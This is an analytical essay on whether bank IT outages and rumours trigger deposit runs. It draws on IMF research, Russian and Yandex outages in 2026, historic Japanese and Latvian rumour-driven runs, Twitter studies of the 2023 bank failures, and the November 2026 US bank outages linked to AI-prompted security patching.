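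The estimate is weaker evidence about outages than it might seem. The malicious incidents the IMF counted include extortion, stolen data, phishing and card skimming as well as disrupted websites, and many of these leave a bank's services working. They exclude failed software updates, so neither TSB's failure nor the Bank of New York's would have counted. Deposits fell somewhat more after attacks that affected over 500 accounts or devices, which suggests that stolen data may matter as much to customers as lost access. The data are also quarterly, so they may miss customers who moved money out in a panic and brought it back a few weeks later.

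Other IMF results also suggest that a typical attack does not come close to starting a run. Share prices fell by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on average after attacks on listed firms of all kinds, and by 0.3 to 0.6% at small firms, which would hardly stand out on an ordinary trading day. The IMF also calculated that losing a quarter of their wholesale deposits would push about 20% of big global banks below the regulatory minimum for liquid assets, and that losing a quarter of their retail deposits would do so for about 60%.

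The IMF concluded in April 2024 that no significant run had yet followed a cyberattack. Four months earlier, a ransomware attack on the cloud provider Trellance had caused outages at 60 US credit unions, which are customer-owned lenders. But the IMF attributed the lack of runs to cyberattacks having so far had little effect on financial transactions, so past attacks don't show what would happen if one stopped a large bank from making payments for several days.

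### Russians take out cash

In February 2026 Russia began routinely jamming mobile signals to counter Ukrainian drones, and the jamming also knocked out card terminals. Cash withdrawals began to rise that month, according to The Moscow Times' *Russians Are Rushing for Cash. Should the Kremlin Be Worried?* (2026). By late August households and businesses had added 2.1 trillion roubles (about $25 billion) to their cash holdings, compared with 1.8 trillion by the same point in 2023, the year of the Wagner mercenary group's brief mutiny. Meduza's *Russia has 2.5 trillion rubles more cash in circulation* (2026) reported that the increase had reached 2.5 trillion by late September.

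Cash withdrawals on this scale put pressure on banks even if nobody doubts their soundness. A bank must buy the notes it hands out from the central bank, so when customers withdraw more cash, banks as a group have to borrow more from the central bank. This shortfall reached 2 trillion roubles in June, Reuters reported, and the central bank thought it could grow to 3.6 trillion by the end of the year. At one central bank auction in June, banks asked for over a third more money than was on offer. The central bank said it was lending banks what they needed and that no further measures were necessary.

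Reuters reported that some people feared terminals would stop working, but the central bank did not mention the shutdowns when it explained the withdrawals. Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chief executive of Sberbank, Russia's largest lender, pointed to tax rises at the start of the year. Small businesses often use cash to avoid tax, so higher taxes give them more reason to use it. Meduza, citing the business news outlet RBC, also linked the move into cash to tax changes and business demand. Separately, a central bank official complained about cash of unknown origin, which he traced to street markets and illegal cryptocurrency exchanges.

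All of these explanations could be partly right. The dates don't help much in choosing between them, because the tax rises and the jamming began within weeks of each other. Comparing regions that had many shutdowns with regions that had few would be a better test. If people withdrew cash because they feared that payment terminals would fail, withdrawals should have risen most where terminals failed most often.

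Even if fear was the main cause, this wasn't an ordinary confidence run, because people doubted the terminals rather than the banks. They had no reason to get to a cash machine before their neighbours unless they thought it would run out. Deposits also apparently kept growing, though more slowly than cash. Banks still came under pressure, at a time when some economists were already worried about a growing share of bad loans.

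### A record outflow at Yandex

On October 11, 2026, Ukrainian drones struck a data centre in Vladimir belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, and its payment and savings service, Yandex Pay, stopped working for many users. Two days later, Meduza's *'Yandex Pay' partially resumes operations after Ukrainian drone strikes on data centers* (2026) reported that some users could make transfers and payments again. Dmitry Pirogov, Yandex's head of financial services, said that many customers could already see and manage their money, and that Yandex was restoring access gradually so the system could handle the load. Plastic cards were fully working by then, according to The Moscow Times' *«Яндекс Пэй» частично восстановил доступ к переводам и платежам* (2026). Yandex offered special terms on savings accounts and loan payments for the week of the outage.

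Early reports made the disruption from Ukraine's data center strikes look like a nuisance. The Moscow Times' *From Banking to Taxis, Ukraine’s Data Center Strikes Disrupt Everyday Life* (2026) quoted a journalist who couldn't log in to Yandex Pay but was still paying for a music subscription that didn't work. He laughed about it and said it was a good thing he used another bank's card for most payments.

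Deposit figures published six weeks later looked worse. On December 1, RBC's *Яндекс Банк столкнулся с рекордным оттоком вкладов в месяц атак на ЦОДы* (2026) reported that household deposits at Yandex's bank had fallen sharply in October, in the largest outflow in the bank's history. Yandex said depositors were already becoming more active again.

This is the best evidence from any of these cases that an outage can make depositors withdraw their money, but it covers only one bank in one month. The outflow was a record for the bank but not necessarily dangerous, and the bank kept operating. Some of the money might have left anyway, since Russians had been moving into cash all year. Drone strikes also differ from software faults because customers may expect another strike soon. Even so, the outage is the most likely reason for October's record outflow.

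| Outage | Cause | Length | Who lost service | What happened to the money | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of New York, 1985 | Flaw in new software | Over a day | Bond dealers and their counterparties | Bank went nearly $30 billion overdrawn; no run by depositors | $22.6 billion Fed loan, repaid the next day |
| TSB, 2018 | Failed move to a new IT platform | Over seven months to return to normal | Many of its 5.2 million customers | No run; 225,492 complaints | £32.7 million in redress, £48.65 million in fines |
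| Russian card terminals, from February 2026 | Jamming of mobile signals | On and off for months | Shops and cardholders where signals failed | Cash holdings up 2.5 trillion roubles by September, partly for other reasons | Central bank lent banks more |
| Yandex Pay, October 2026 | Drone strike on a data centre | Partly restored after two days | Users of the app | Largest ever outflow of household deposits in one month | Service returned; Yandex says depositors are more active again |

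### Slow switching or a run?

The length of an outage doesn't explain these outcomes by itself. TSB's problems lasted months without causing a run. The worst of Yandex's outage lasted only days, yet it had its record outflow that month. The Bank of New York needed a loan on the first night. How long a bank can cope depends partly on its business, because a clearing bank has to settle every evening, while a household bank's customers can often wait until their next bill is due.

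A complete outage also stops a run while it lasts, since customers who can't log in can't move their money. The risk comes when service returns and everyone who has been waiting can act at once. Yandex restored access gradually for technical reasons, but that would also have spread out any withdrawals.

Seeing their balances probably reassures customers. A customer who can't make a payment but sees the right balance knows the bank still has a record of the money, while one who sees no balance or a wrong one may wonder whether the record has survived. Pirogov seems to have understood this, because he told customers they could see their money before he told them they could manage it. These outages don't show how much a visible balance matters, though, because customers usually lost access to their balances and to payments at about the same time.

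There is much stronger evidence that existing doubts about a bank matter. Northern Rock had already lost the confidence of its lenders when its website failed. The runs reported in old American newspapers also caused weak banks to fail far more often than strong ones. Volcker said that the Fed could lend to the Bank of New York because it knew the bank and considered it reputable. The decision would have been much harder to make at two in the morning if the same software fault had hit a bank with a doubtful reputation.

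The effect of an outage also depends on whether one bank is down or many. Customers of a single broken bank can send their money to a rival once the service returns. When terminals fail everywhere, no bank is obviously safer, so people turn to cash, which leaves every bank a little short at once. A central bank can replace that money for all of them, as Russia's did. On October 14, three days after the strike on Yandex, users also reported that Sberbank's online banking and payments were failing, according to Meduza's *Users start reporting outages in Sberbank services after Ukrainian drone attack* (2026). That left worried Yandex customers with one fewer safe place to send money. Simultaneous outages, like those in the US in November 2026, may therefore make switching banks less attractive and people more worried about all banks.

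### The runs that nobody recorded

The Bank of New York's loan was the largest the Fed had ever made through its standing lending facility, but few people heard about it at the time. Three weeks later, the Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank 'Glitch'* called the incident "little-publicized". Without the congressional hearing, historians might know almost nothing about it. Smaller loans to banks with smaller faults rarely lead to hearings, and neither the bank nor its central bank has much reason to publicize them.

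Emergency lending creates a selection problem in the record of past outages. The outages without runs include both cases where depositors were never going to leave and cases where emergency lending prevented a run. The record therefore makes outages look safer than they would be for a bank that couldn't borrow, perhaps because the same fault had cut it off from its lenders.

The record is also biased in the other direction. Volcker told Congress that computer interruptions at banks, and at the Fed itself, were not unusual and typically caused delays of minutes or hours. Hardly anyone writes about those, so a list of well-known outages leaves out a very large number of harmless ones. Counting them all would make the estimated chance that any one outage leads to a run very small. The chance could still be much higher for a long outage at a bank that depositors already doubt, but there are too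 few recorded cases to estimate it.

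## How have rumours started runs?

Rumours have started runs at banks with working computers and sound finances. During an outage, customers have to rely on other people's accounts of what has happened, so they may be more likely than usual to believe a rumour. In past cases, false rumours have easily filled branches with worried customers, but the amount withdrawn seems usually to have been much smaller than the queues suggested.

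### A joke about robbers

The best-documented run started by a rumour happened in Aichi prefecture, Japan, in December 1973. The details survive because the police investigated it as a possible crime. A high school student had a job lined up at Toyokawa Shinkin, a local credit association. On December 8, two friends teased her that credit associations were dangerous, meaning robbers might hold them up. She took the joke seriously and asked a relative about it that evening.

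According to Arima, Saito and colleagues (2019), in *A Study of the Consistency Between Theoretical and Experimental Analysis*, the relative assumed that she meant Toyokawa Shinkin in particular and asked another relative, who lived near it. That relative told a hairdresser that the association seemed to be in trouble. A dry cleaner was in the room when the hairdresser passed this on, and his wife soon heard it too. After that, people no longer said that Toyokawa Shinkin might be in trouble, but that it was going to fail.

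On December 13, a customer used the phone in the dry cleaner's shop to ask his wife to withdraw 1.2 million yen, which he needed for business. He had not heard the rumour. The cleaner's wife overheard him and concluded that he was getting his money out in time, so she had her husband withdraw 1.8 million yen. The couple then phoned about 20 acquaintances, one of whom spread the news by amateur radio. Fifty-nine people rushed to the association that day and withdrew about 50 million yen.

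The association's first attempts to calm customers backfired. It put up a notice inviting anyone worried about its management to come upstairs, and customers decided that liquidation talks were going on there. Staff tried to shorten the queue by paying out principal first and interest later, which customers took as a sign that the association couldn't pay interest. Nagaoka and Takemura (2008), in *Case Studies of Bank Run in Financial Institutions*, report 1,650 withdrawals totalling about 490 million yen at one branch, and withdrawals totalling about 2 billion yen across the association.

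The run subsided after the Bank of Japan sent cash. Staff stacked it a metre high and five metres wide in front of the main vault, where customers could see it. A central bank official told reporters that the association was sound, and newspapers reported that the rumour was false. Some residents still argued that three girls chatting could not have caused the run, so the police must be covering up a conspiracy.

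The rumour was entirely false, but the people who spread it had reasons to believe it. The dry cleaner had lost money when a finance company in the next town failed in 1966. The oil crisis had already caused panic buying of toilet paper, and Toyokawa Shinkin was in effect the only financial institution in the area. The average withdrawal at the branch was about 300,000 yen. Japan had insured deposits up to 1 million yen since 1971, so many depositors were probably withdrawing money that was already safe. Few seem to have known about the insurance.

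Arima and colleagues think the overheard phone call contributed much to the run, because people tend to believe what they overhear more readily than what someone tells them directly. They compare it to an unintended effect in their own laboratory experiment. Students at Kansai University played depositors, who clicked a button to withdraw their money and did nothing to leave it in. The banks failed more often than theory predicted, and the researchers suspected that the students could hear one another clicking. They added a second button for leaving the money in, so that everybody clicked, and failures became rare. They ran the new version after the old one, not alongside it, so something else may have changed too. But the result fits Chari and Jagannathan's model of depositors who watch the queue.

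### By email and by text message

Thirty years later, a woman in her twenties sent an email claiming that Saga Bank, also in Japan, would fail on December 26, 2003, and recipients forwarded it as a chain email. On the evening of December 25, about 200 people were queuing at the head office's cash machines, and other customers joined when they saw the queue. Nagaoka and Takemura report that customers withdrew 18 billion yen more than on the same day a year earlier, in 32,000 more transactions. The bank was sound, and police referred the woman to prosecutors for damaging its credit. Arima and colleagues suggest that people probably believed her partly because Japan was in a slump, firms needed cash at the end of the year, and a mutual aid cooperative in Saga had failed a few months before.

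Swedbank, the largest bank in Latvia, had a similar run in December 2011. The Baltic Times' *Swedbank denies rumors of financial crisis* (2011) lists two of the rumours, that the bank had halted operations in Estonia and that its cash machines in Sweden could not issue cash. A Latvian regulator said the rumours appeared to have spread through social media and text messages, according to The Local's *Swedbank hit by 'Twitter-generated' Latvia panic* (2011). A Lithuanian bank, Snoras, had collapsed the month before during a fraud investigation and brought down its Latvian subsidiary, Krajbanka.

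*Wave of panic cash withdrawals sweeps Latvia* (Paterson, 2011) reported that 126 of Swedbank's 298 Latvian cash machines had run out of notes after customers withdrew more than 10 million lats, or about £12 million. *Merry Crisis and a Happy New Fear* (Oborune, 2011) later put the total at more than 36 million lats. This was less than 1% of the bank's assets, which were over 4 billion lats. By comparison, the median bank that suffered a run in March 2023 lost 4% in a week. *Don't believe the Swedbank collapse rumors* (Karlsson, 2011) pointed out that the bank was profitable and could get all the cash it needed from its Swedish parent, which could borrow from Sweden's central bank.

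Nearby machines belonging to other Nordic banks kept working normally, so customers who doubted Swedbank had other banks to turn to. The Baltic Times' *Rumors hit Swedbank* (2011) reports that the prime minister said somebody had spread the rumours deliberately to destabilize Latvia, and that the Security Police opened a criminal investigation. The police were still looking for the source a month later, when Swedbank announced a large write-down of its Latvian business. The write-down didn't affect the bank's ability to pay depositors, though people who had queued in December might have felt vindicated by it. It was a write-down of goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a business above the value of its net assets.

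### When the rumour was true, or nearly

Some rumours start runs because they are true. In July 1995, Tokyo's government ordered a failing lender, Cosmo Credit Cooperative, to suspend business. Around the same time, rumours spread that Kizu Credit Cooperative in Osaka was in trouble, and its deposits fell day after day. In August, Osaka prefecture ordered Kizu to stop all business except repaying deposits. Depositors rushed to its branches, and television news showed the crowds. Inspectors had found that about 83% of its loans were bad. Nagaoka and Takemura blame the final shortage of cash mainly on large banks, which had steered deposits to Kizu and quickly pulled them out after regulators objected to the practice. At Northern Rock, too, withdrawals by professional investors did more harm than withdrawals by the people shown queuing on television.

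In March 1927, Japan's finance minister told a parliamentary committee that Tokyo Watanabe Bank had finally failed. The bank was still open, though close to failing for lack of funds, and the run that followed his remark closed it. Thirty-one banks suspended business in March and April. Nagaoka and Takemura note that depositors had reason to run on any bad news, because two of the banks that failed wrote off more than 40% of their deposits. Two others repaid everything, but over ten years.

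| Institution | What people heard | How it spread | Withdrawals | True? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Watanabe Bank, 1927 | It had failed | Finance minister's remark in parliament | A run that the bank couldn't meet | Partly: it was open but nearly out of funds | Closed |
| Toyokawa Shinkin, 1973 | It was going to fail | Conversation, phone, amateur radio | About 2 billion yen | No | Survived with central bank cash |
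| Kizu Credit Cooperative, 1995 | It was in trouble | Talk after another lender's suspension, then television | Daily outflows, then a rush | Yes | Failed |
| Saga Bank, 2003 | It would fail on December 26 | Chain email | 18 billion yen more than a year earlier, in one day | No | Survived |
| Swedbank in Latvia, 2011 | It was close to collapse | Social media and text messages | Over 36 million lats | No | Survived; its parent could supply cash |

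### Twitter in March 2023

These cases don't show how much the channel matters. Saga Bank might have had a run even if the rumour had spread by telephone, and Swedbank might have had one without Twitter. To measure the effect of social media, researchers need many banks with different amounts of online discussion, and they got such a sample in the weeks around Silicon Valley Bank's failure.

Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, collected about 5.4 million tweets from January 2020 to March 13, 2023, that mentioned a US bank by its stock ticker. They ranked the banks by how much people had tweeted about them before the run. They had no hourly or daily deposit data, so they used the fall in each bank's share price as a stand-in for the severity of the run. In the latest version, from August 2025, banks with high exposure to Twitter lost 4.3 percentage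 points more of their stock market value than other banks. The gap was 6.6 points in the June 2023 version.

Twitter seems to have mattered most at banks that already had problems. In the 2023 version, the economists looked at banks with both large unrecognized losses on their assets and many uninsured deposits. The banks in this group that were discussed most on Twitter lost about 30% of their market value between March 6 and March 14, compared with 15% for the least discussed. Banks with high Twitter exposure also lost more uninsured deposits over the quarter, especially if they had the same two weaknesses.

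It is hard to tell whether the posts caused withdrawals or just reported them. The economists measured exposure before the run began, so the run can't have caused the exposure. But customers of a bank that people tweet about a lot may be people who would have heard the news anyway. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were mostly technology startups whose founders and investors already knew one another, and they could have coordinated by phone.

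In the hourly data, heavy tweeting about a bank over four hours predicted a fall in its share price in the next hour, even after the economists accounted for earlier falls. People were therefore probably not just tweeting about losses that had already happened. But both the tweets and the fall could have come from the same piece of news, if people tweeted about it immediately and investors took a few hours to act on it. Share prices also reflect the fears of shareholders, who may not be depositors, and the deposit figures are quarterly, so they can't show whether a withdrawal came before or after a tweet.

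The first tweets about Silicon Valley Bank on March 8 mostly used its ticker, as investors do, and a wave of tweets using its name followed. This is what we would expect if depositors learned of the trouble from investors. The economists also found clear cases of misinformation spreading during the run, though much of the alarm was accurate because the bank had large losses.

In the 2023 version of their paper, Cookson and colleagues reported that tweets with a more negative tone led to larger share price losses within minutes. Their revised abstract concludes instead that negative sentiment does not amplify the risk of a run, and that the risk depends on the amount of attention, particularly when people retweet widely. If that is right, a frightening post about AI would be dangerous mainly because it gets people talking about the bank, and a funny post might do nearly as much harm.

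*Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) found a similar effect outside a crisis. For each quarter from 2009 to 2022, they sorted US banks with listed parent companies into thirds by the number of recent tweets mentioning the parent's ticker, and measured how strongly deposits responded to poor profits. Compared with the least discussed third, non-core deposits, the large or brokered kinds that move most easily, responded 41% more strongly in the middle third and 74% more strongly in the most discussed third. Ordinary checking and savings accounts showed no such difference. Attention made no difference at banks whose profits were better than normal.

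Banks that attract tweets may differ in other ways that affect their deposits, so Gam and colleagues compared heavily discussed banks with similar but little-discussed ones, and the result held. They also studied what happened after Twitter doubled the length limit on tweets to 280 characters in November 2017. Banks that had received little attention then received more, and their non-core deposits became more sensitive to poor profits. This is useful evidence, but the limit changed for all banks at once, so anything else that affected the little-discussed banks around that time could distort the comparison.

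### What people say they would do

False stories about banks have become much cheaper to produce. In February 2025, two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, published a study in which they showed 500 UK residents AI-generated fake news and social media posts about banks. Afterwards, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and another 27.2% said they were somewhat likely to, according to Tech Monitor. The firms estimated that £10 spent on advertising such material could move as much as £1 million of deposits.

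The poll shows that many people find such stories alarming, but the cost estimate is far too uncertain to rely on. Cyprus Mail reports that the firms based it on average deposits, the price of advertising and a guess at how many people would see the material. Tech Monitor also reports their projection that 1,000 advertisements would prompt at least 405 people to act. That is about two in five, fewer than the three in five who told the pollsters they were likely to move their money, but the projection is probably still far too high. Moving money takes more effort than answering a survey, because it means opening another account, redirecting a salary and changing regular payments. Most people would also check the story or ask somebody first.

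The 2011 run on Swedbank in Latvia gives a better idea of what people actually do. Rumours about the bank were on the news across the country and customers emptied two-fifths of its cash machines, yet it lost under 1% of its assets. If three-fifths of its customers had moved their savings, it would have lost many times that. But customers then mostly queued for cash, and a customer with a banking app can move more money faster, so losses in a similar run today may be larger.

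The two firms also had something to gain from a worrying result. They work in communications and in countering disinformation, and the study recommends that banks monitor social media and link it to their systems for tracking withdrawals. Woody Malouf, head of financial crime at the British fintech company Revolut, called an industry event of this kind unlikely but possible, and that seems about right.

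### Why some rumours finish a bank

The false rumours in the table didn't bring down any banks, as the two institutions that closed were already in deep trouble. Correia and colleagues found much the same in the American runs they studied that began with false information. Banks that survived such a run lost deposits worth about 5% of their assets but regained them within two years. Their lending was still about 5% lower after three years, so a false rumour about a sound bank can hurt its borrowers for longer than it hurts the bank.

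Their list may leave out some false rumours that brought down banks. They counted a run as starting with false information only if a newspaper had explicitly called the information false, and a reporter is much more likely to do that when the bank is still open than when it has just failed. But historians hear little about rumours that nobody believed, which makes rumours in general look more powerful than they are.

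Nearly all the depositors in these cases had also recently seen another institution fail. The earlier failure came a few weeks before in Latvia, a few months before in Saga, and about a month before in Osaka. The dry cleaner in Aichi still remembered a loss from seven years before. This alone would be weak evidence, because people looking back for an explanation can usually find some earlier failure. But in the American records, a run at another bank in the same city was also one of the best predictors of a run. A rumour about a bank seems to catch on where people have recent reason to think that banks fail.

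A rumour about one bank can also affect others. During the Toyokawa run, Toyohashi, a neighbouring credit association whose written name differed by a single character, stocked up on cash in case customers confused the two. Similar confusion would be likely if several banks failed to process payments in the same week, as in November 2026, and customers who had heard that AI was responsible might not know which banks used it.

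The sound banks in the table could answer a rumour by paying everyone who asked. Toyokawa Shinkin handed out money in front of a wall of banknotes, and Swedbank's customers could see cash coming out of the machines that still had some. A bank can't pay everyone who asks during an outage until its systems are back.

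## What happened when US banks went down in November 2026?

On Monday, November 16, 2026, customers of Chase, the largest bank in the United States, spent much of the day unable to log in or move money. Customers of several other big banks reported problems that afternoon. Two days later a senator's office was blaming hurried repairs of software flaws that AI had found, and nearly half of voters in a poll that week suspected a coordinated attack. The news coverage describes anxious shoppers and an emergency official who took out extra cash, but no rapid loss of deposits at any bank. This suggests that an outage, a rumour and an AI attribution are not enough to start a run.

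That is mildly reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The big banks had their problems before most people heard the AI explanation, and the public figures on deposits and cash are delayed and imprecise.

### From email to Apple Pay

The outages began outside banking, when Microsoft's Outlook email and Teams messaging services failed on Thursday, November 12. *Major banks go down in America's everything-is-broken era* (Rahmanan, 2026) reported effects in more than 70 countries and territories. Microsoft restored service on Saturday. *Days after Microsoft and the FAA went dark* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company attributed the failure to a technical problem and ruled out a cyberattack and AI.

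On Friday, November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped flights across the country for about four hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed an upgrade from copper wire to fiber-optic cable at a single site. The change flooded routers throughout the air traffic system with more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, disrupting some radar feeds. The FAA said its failure was unrelated to Microsoft's. Workday, which sells payroll and personnel software, also had an outage that day.

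Bank outages followed on Monday. Downdetector, a website that collects user complaints, had nearly 4,500 about Chase shortly after 1:30 p.m. and more than 20,000 by 2:22 p.m. By 2 p.m. it had roughly 2,000 complaints about Bank of America and 1,000 each about Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank. Complaints also spiked for Capital One, Truist and Zelle, the network that many banks use for instant transfers between customers.

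Those numbers are better evidence of an outage at Chase than at the other banks. Downdetector counts complaints and doesn't confirm outages, and banks are connected closely enough that a fault at one can look like a fault at another. A Wells Fargo customer waiting for a transfer from a Chase account might well have complained about Wells Fargo, or about Zelle. Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to other apps, said its own network was working normally but that it was having trouble connecting to Chase. So Monday may have been one large outage and a few small ones, plus some confusion about which company was at fault.

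A Chase spokesperson told Gioino that "a technical issue" was slowing some transactions and that customers "still have access to their accounts and funds". But many customers couldn't log in. Chase acknowledged that the problem had reached some branches, and an anonymous bank worker wrote on Reddit that they hadn't been able to serve a single client all day. Wells Fargo did not confirm an outage, and Bank of America and U.S. Bank had offered no explanation by Monday afternoon. Chase had a worse outage in 2010, when its online banking was down for more than a day. After that outage, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, apologized, and the bank promised to refund late fees to customers who called and asked.

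Apple's App Store and its payment service, Apple Pay, failed on Tuesday, November 17. That week United Airlines also temporarily halted departures, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codes, lost an internal network for classified messages.

Authorities had identified no common cause for the Microsoft, FAA and bank failures when Rahmanan wrote on the Monday. Almost three weeks later, on December 5, Kansas Press Association's *Why conspiracy theories thrive during uncertainty* (2026) reported that officials had still found no evidence connecting the incidents. Sabin's *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (2026) reported that Downdetector had recorded more outages in the seven days to that Monday than in any other week of the past year, but that the longer record contains comparable periods.

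### How AI got into the explanation

The first event people blamed on AI was the FAA's halt to flights on Friday. Sabin reports that people online quickly assumed an AI tool the agency was rolling out had caused it. Duffy's explanation, which involved copper and fiber, didn't support this. By the time the banks failed, the two organizations that had explained their problems had both given causes that didn't involve AI, and one had explicitly denied that AI was responsible.

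Over the next two days, officials denied that a cyberattack had caused the outages. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, told reporters on Tuesday that he could say with "98 percent certainty" that this was not a cyberattack. He blamed organizations for putting "new technology" on top of very old computers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on Wednesday, November 18, that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". Neither explanation mentions AI, though either could describe a botched security patch.

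The same day, the *Washington Sun* reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress that patches for flaws found by AI had caused the disruptions. An unnamed congressional official told the paper that institutions were pushing through many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for". A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, separately told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA's outage and to the "banking outages".

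| Date | Who | What they said | Which outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 13 | People on social media | An AI tool at the FAA was responsible | Grounded flights |
| By November 16 | Microsoft | A technical problem; no cyberattack, no AI | Its own |
| November 16 | Chase | "A technical issue" | Its own |
| November 17 | Markwayne Mullin | New technology on top of old computers; almost certainly no cyberattack | The whole series |
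| November 18 | Jay Clayton | Separate outages from maintenance and technical changes | The whole series |
| November 18 | Senator Warner's spokesperson | Botched patches for flaws that AI had found | The NSA and the banks |
| November 18 | An unnamed congressional official | Too many patches at once | Not specified |
| November 24 | Brian Moynihan, Bank of America | Real-time security patching prompted by AI | Banks |

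The three claims about patches on November 18 may well come from one source. If the banks and the NSA briefed Congress, the senator's office and the congressional official probably both learned the explanation from that briefing. Tangermann and other journalists then repeated the *Washington Sun*'s story. Everything the public heard about patches that Wednesday could have started with the banks' and the NSA's account of their own actions.

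Moynihan's statement is better evidence because he put his name to it and was in a position to know about his own bank. Betz published it on November 24, eight days after the outage. It was also credible because Bank of America had disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is unusually good at finding them. When 4,000 people rush to change a bank's software, some of the changes will break things.

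He had a motive for offering this explanation too, because a bank looks better if it broke its own service while protecting customers from hackers than if it was simply careless. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, also blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the outages, and his company sells protection against the attacks that the patches are meant to stop. These motives don't make the explanation wrong, and I'd be surprised if patching had nothing to do with the outages. But "AI-driven patches" describes only a kind of mistake, and finding out which change broke which bank takes longer than a news cycle.

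The explanation also applies only to the banks and the NSA, because Microsoft and the FAA had given other causes. Even among the banks, it points only to a shared pressure, since each bank could have installed a different patch and broken a different system, though to depositors that is still a shared weakness.

### A fake statement from Jamie Dimon

Many other explanations circulated alongside the official ones. PeakMetrics, a company that monitors social media, analyzed posts about six of the outages for Sabin. More than half the posts about Chase's outage linked it to other recent failures. One widely repeated claim relied on a fabricated statement attributed to Dimon and added to speculation that North Korean and Russian hackers had brought the banks down. During the Microsoft outage, accounts that looked automated posted identical messages linking it to bank outages in Japan and Paraguay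 and to the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

PeakMetrics estimated that bots wrote about 30% of the posts promoting conspiracy theories, including 31% of those about Bank of America. These figures alone don't show a coordinated campaign, because bots also seem to write many ordinary posts. In the one comparison PeakMetrics gave, for the Workday outage, bots wrote 34% of the conspiratorial posts and 27% of the rest. The company said that most of the activity was aimed at gaming the platforms' algorithms, with some foreign influence that it couldn't measure precisely. It also relied on software to decide which accounts were bots and which posts were conspiratorial, and the software might have counted posts like "first my flight, now my bank", which links two outages without alleging a plot.

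Time seems to have mattered more. Speculative posts about Microsoft nearly tripled on the second day, after the outage had passed 12 hours, and by then almost one post in five offered an alternative explanation. Chase's customers had a shorter wait, but it began on the fourth day after Microsoft failed, when a theory that everything was connected was already circulating. If attention matters more than tone, as Cookson and colleagues concluded, bots could add to the danger even when hardly anyone believes them.

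Some senior politicians were also alarmed. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said on Tuesday that it was unclear whether the outages were purely an infrastructure problem or involved "some malignant activity". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if they weren't connected.

### What voters believed

Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,050 likely voters within days of the outages, on November 18, 19 and 22. *Tech Troubles*, published on November 24 with a margin of error of 3 percentage points, found that 46% thought the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack on US infrastructure, 28% thought they were just a coincidence, and 26% weren't sure.

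By then Mullin and Clayton had both denied an attack, so many people either hadn't heard the denials or hadn't believed them. The answer options probably inflated the result. Someone who had read that banks were breaking their own systems with rushed patches might not call that a coincidence, and it isn't a coordinated attack, so the only answer left was "not sure". Quite a few respondents may have been in that position, since the patch story had broken on the first day of interviewing.

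Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to suspect an attack. *Are Tech Outages Just Glitches, Or Part Of A Plan?*, an article on the partisan website Conservative HQ, relays a survey breakdown in which 48% of Democrats, 46% of Republicans and 43% of unaffiliated voters suspected one. With a few hundred people in each group, those differences are too small to mean anything. Women were more suspicious than men, by 50% to 42%, and that gap is probably real.

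The Economist and YouGov polled Americans on November 20 to 23, between the patch story and Moynihan's statement. According to YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026), about two-thirds thought major outages had been happening more often than usual, and 65% were very or somewhat worried about major cyberattacks on US computer systems, though only 27% were very worried. Downdetector's count also showed major outages happening more often than usual.

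People had some reason to suspect that the failures were connected. Email, air travel and several banks had failed within five days, and the officials who said there was no connection could not yet fully explain each failure. PBS News' *Why do people believe recent tech failures must be connected?* (2026) attributed the suspicion to the way brains and social media work, which is surely part of the explanation.

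None of these poll questions were about deposits. A person can believe that foreign hackers took down Chase and still leave their salary there, because it is insured or because they can't think of a bank that hackers couldn't reach. The polls measure how receptive people were to a frightening story, and several more things have to happen after that before people move their money.

### Generators, canned food and a little cash

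Worried people bought emergency supplies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October*, reported that Costco had sold out of 21 of the 26 expensive generators on its website. Survival Frog, which sells emergency food and radios, said its sales between October 27 and November 16 were up 450% from the weeks before. CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters* (2026) also described surging sales of generators and canned goods at Walmart.

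Most of this came before the bank outages, so it can't have been a reaction to them. The generators were counted on Sunday night, November 15, the evening before Chase's trouble began. Costco's finance chief, Gary Millerchip, said that sales of rice, water, batteries and generators had strengthened toward the end of October, two weeks before Microsoft's outage. By then the British government had launched a campaign urging families to keep three days of water, food and cash at home, and the Pentagon wanted its major bases to be able to run on their own for 90 days.

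Much of the coverage also traces back to a single analyst, David Bellinger of Mizuho Securities. He told clients that anxiety about the Microsoft outage, the grounded flights and apocalyptic talk on social media was driving the buying, and raised his price target for Costco's shares at the same time. *The Public Is Prepping for Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) relied on him too. Costco reported that sales grew 8.1% in the four weeks to November 1, the same pace as earlier in its financial year. Mizuho estimated that growth then rose to 11% or 12%, though early holiday shopping may account for some of that.

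There is far less evidence about cash. Two officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told the *Washington Post* that they had trouble believing the outages were a coincidence, and one of them had taken out extra cash. The headline of Ma (2026), *Even FEMA officials are worried about the string of outages*, described more than one official withdrawing cash, but the evidence is an anecdote about one unnamed person. That person plans for disasters for a living and took the risk seriously, but was probably preparing for cards to stop working. Some Russians may have done the same during the mobile shutdowns.

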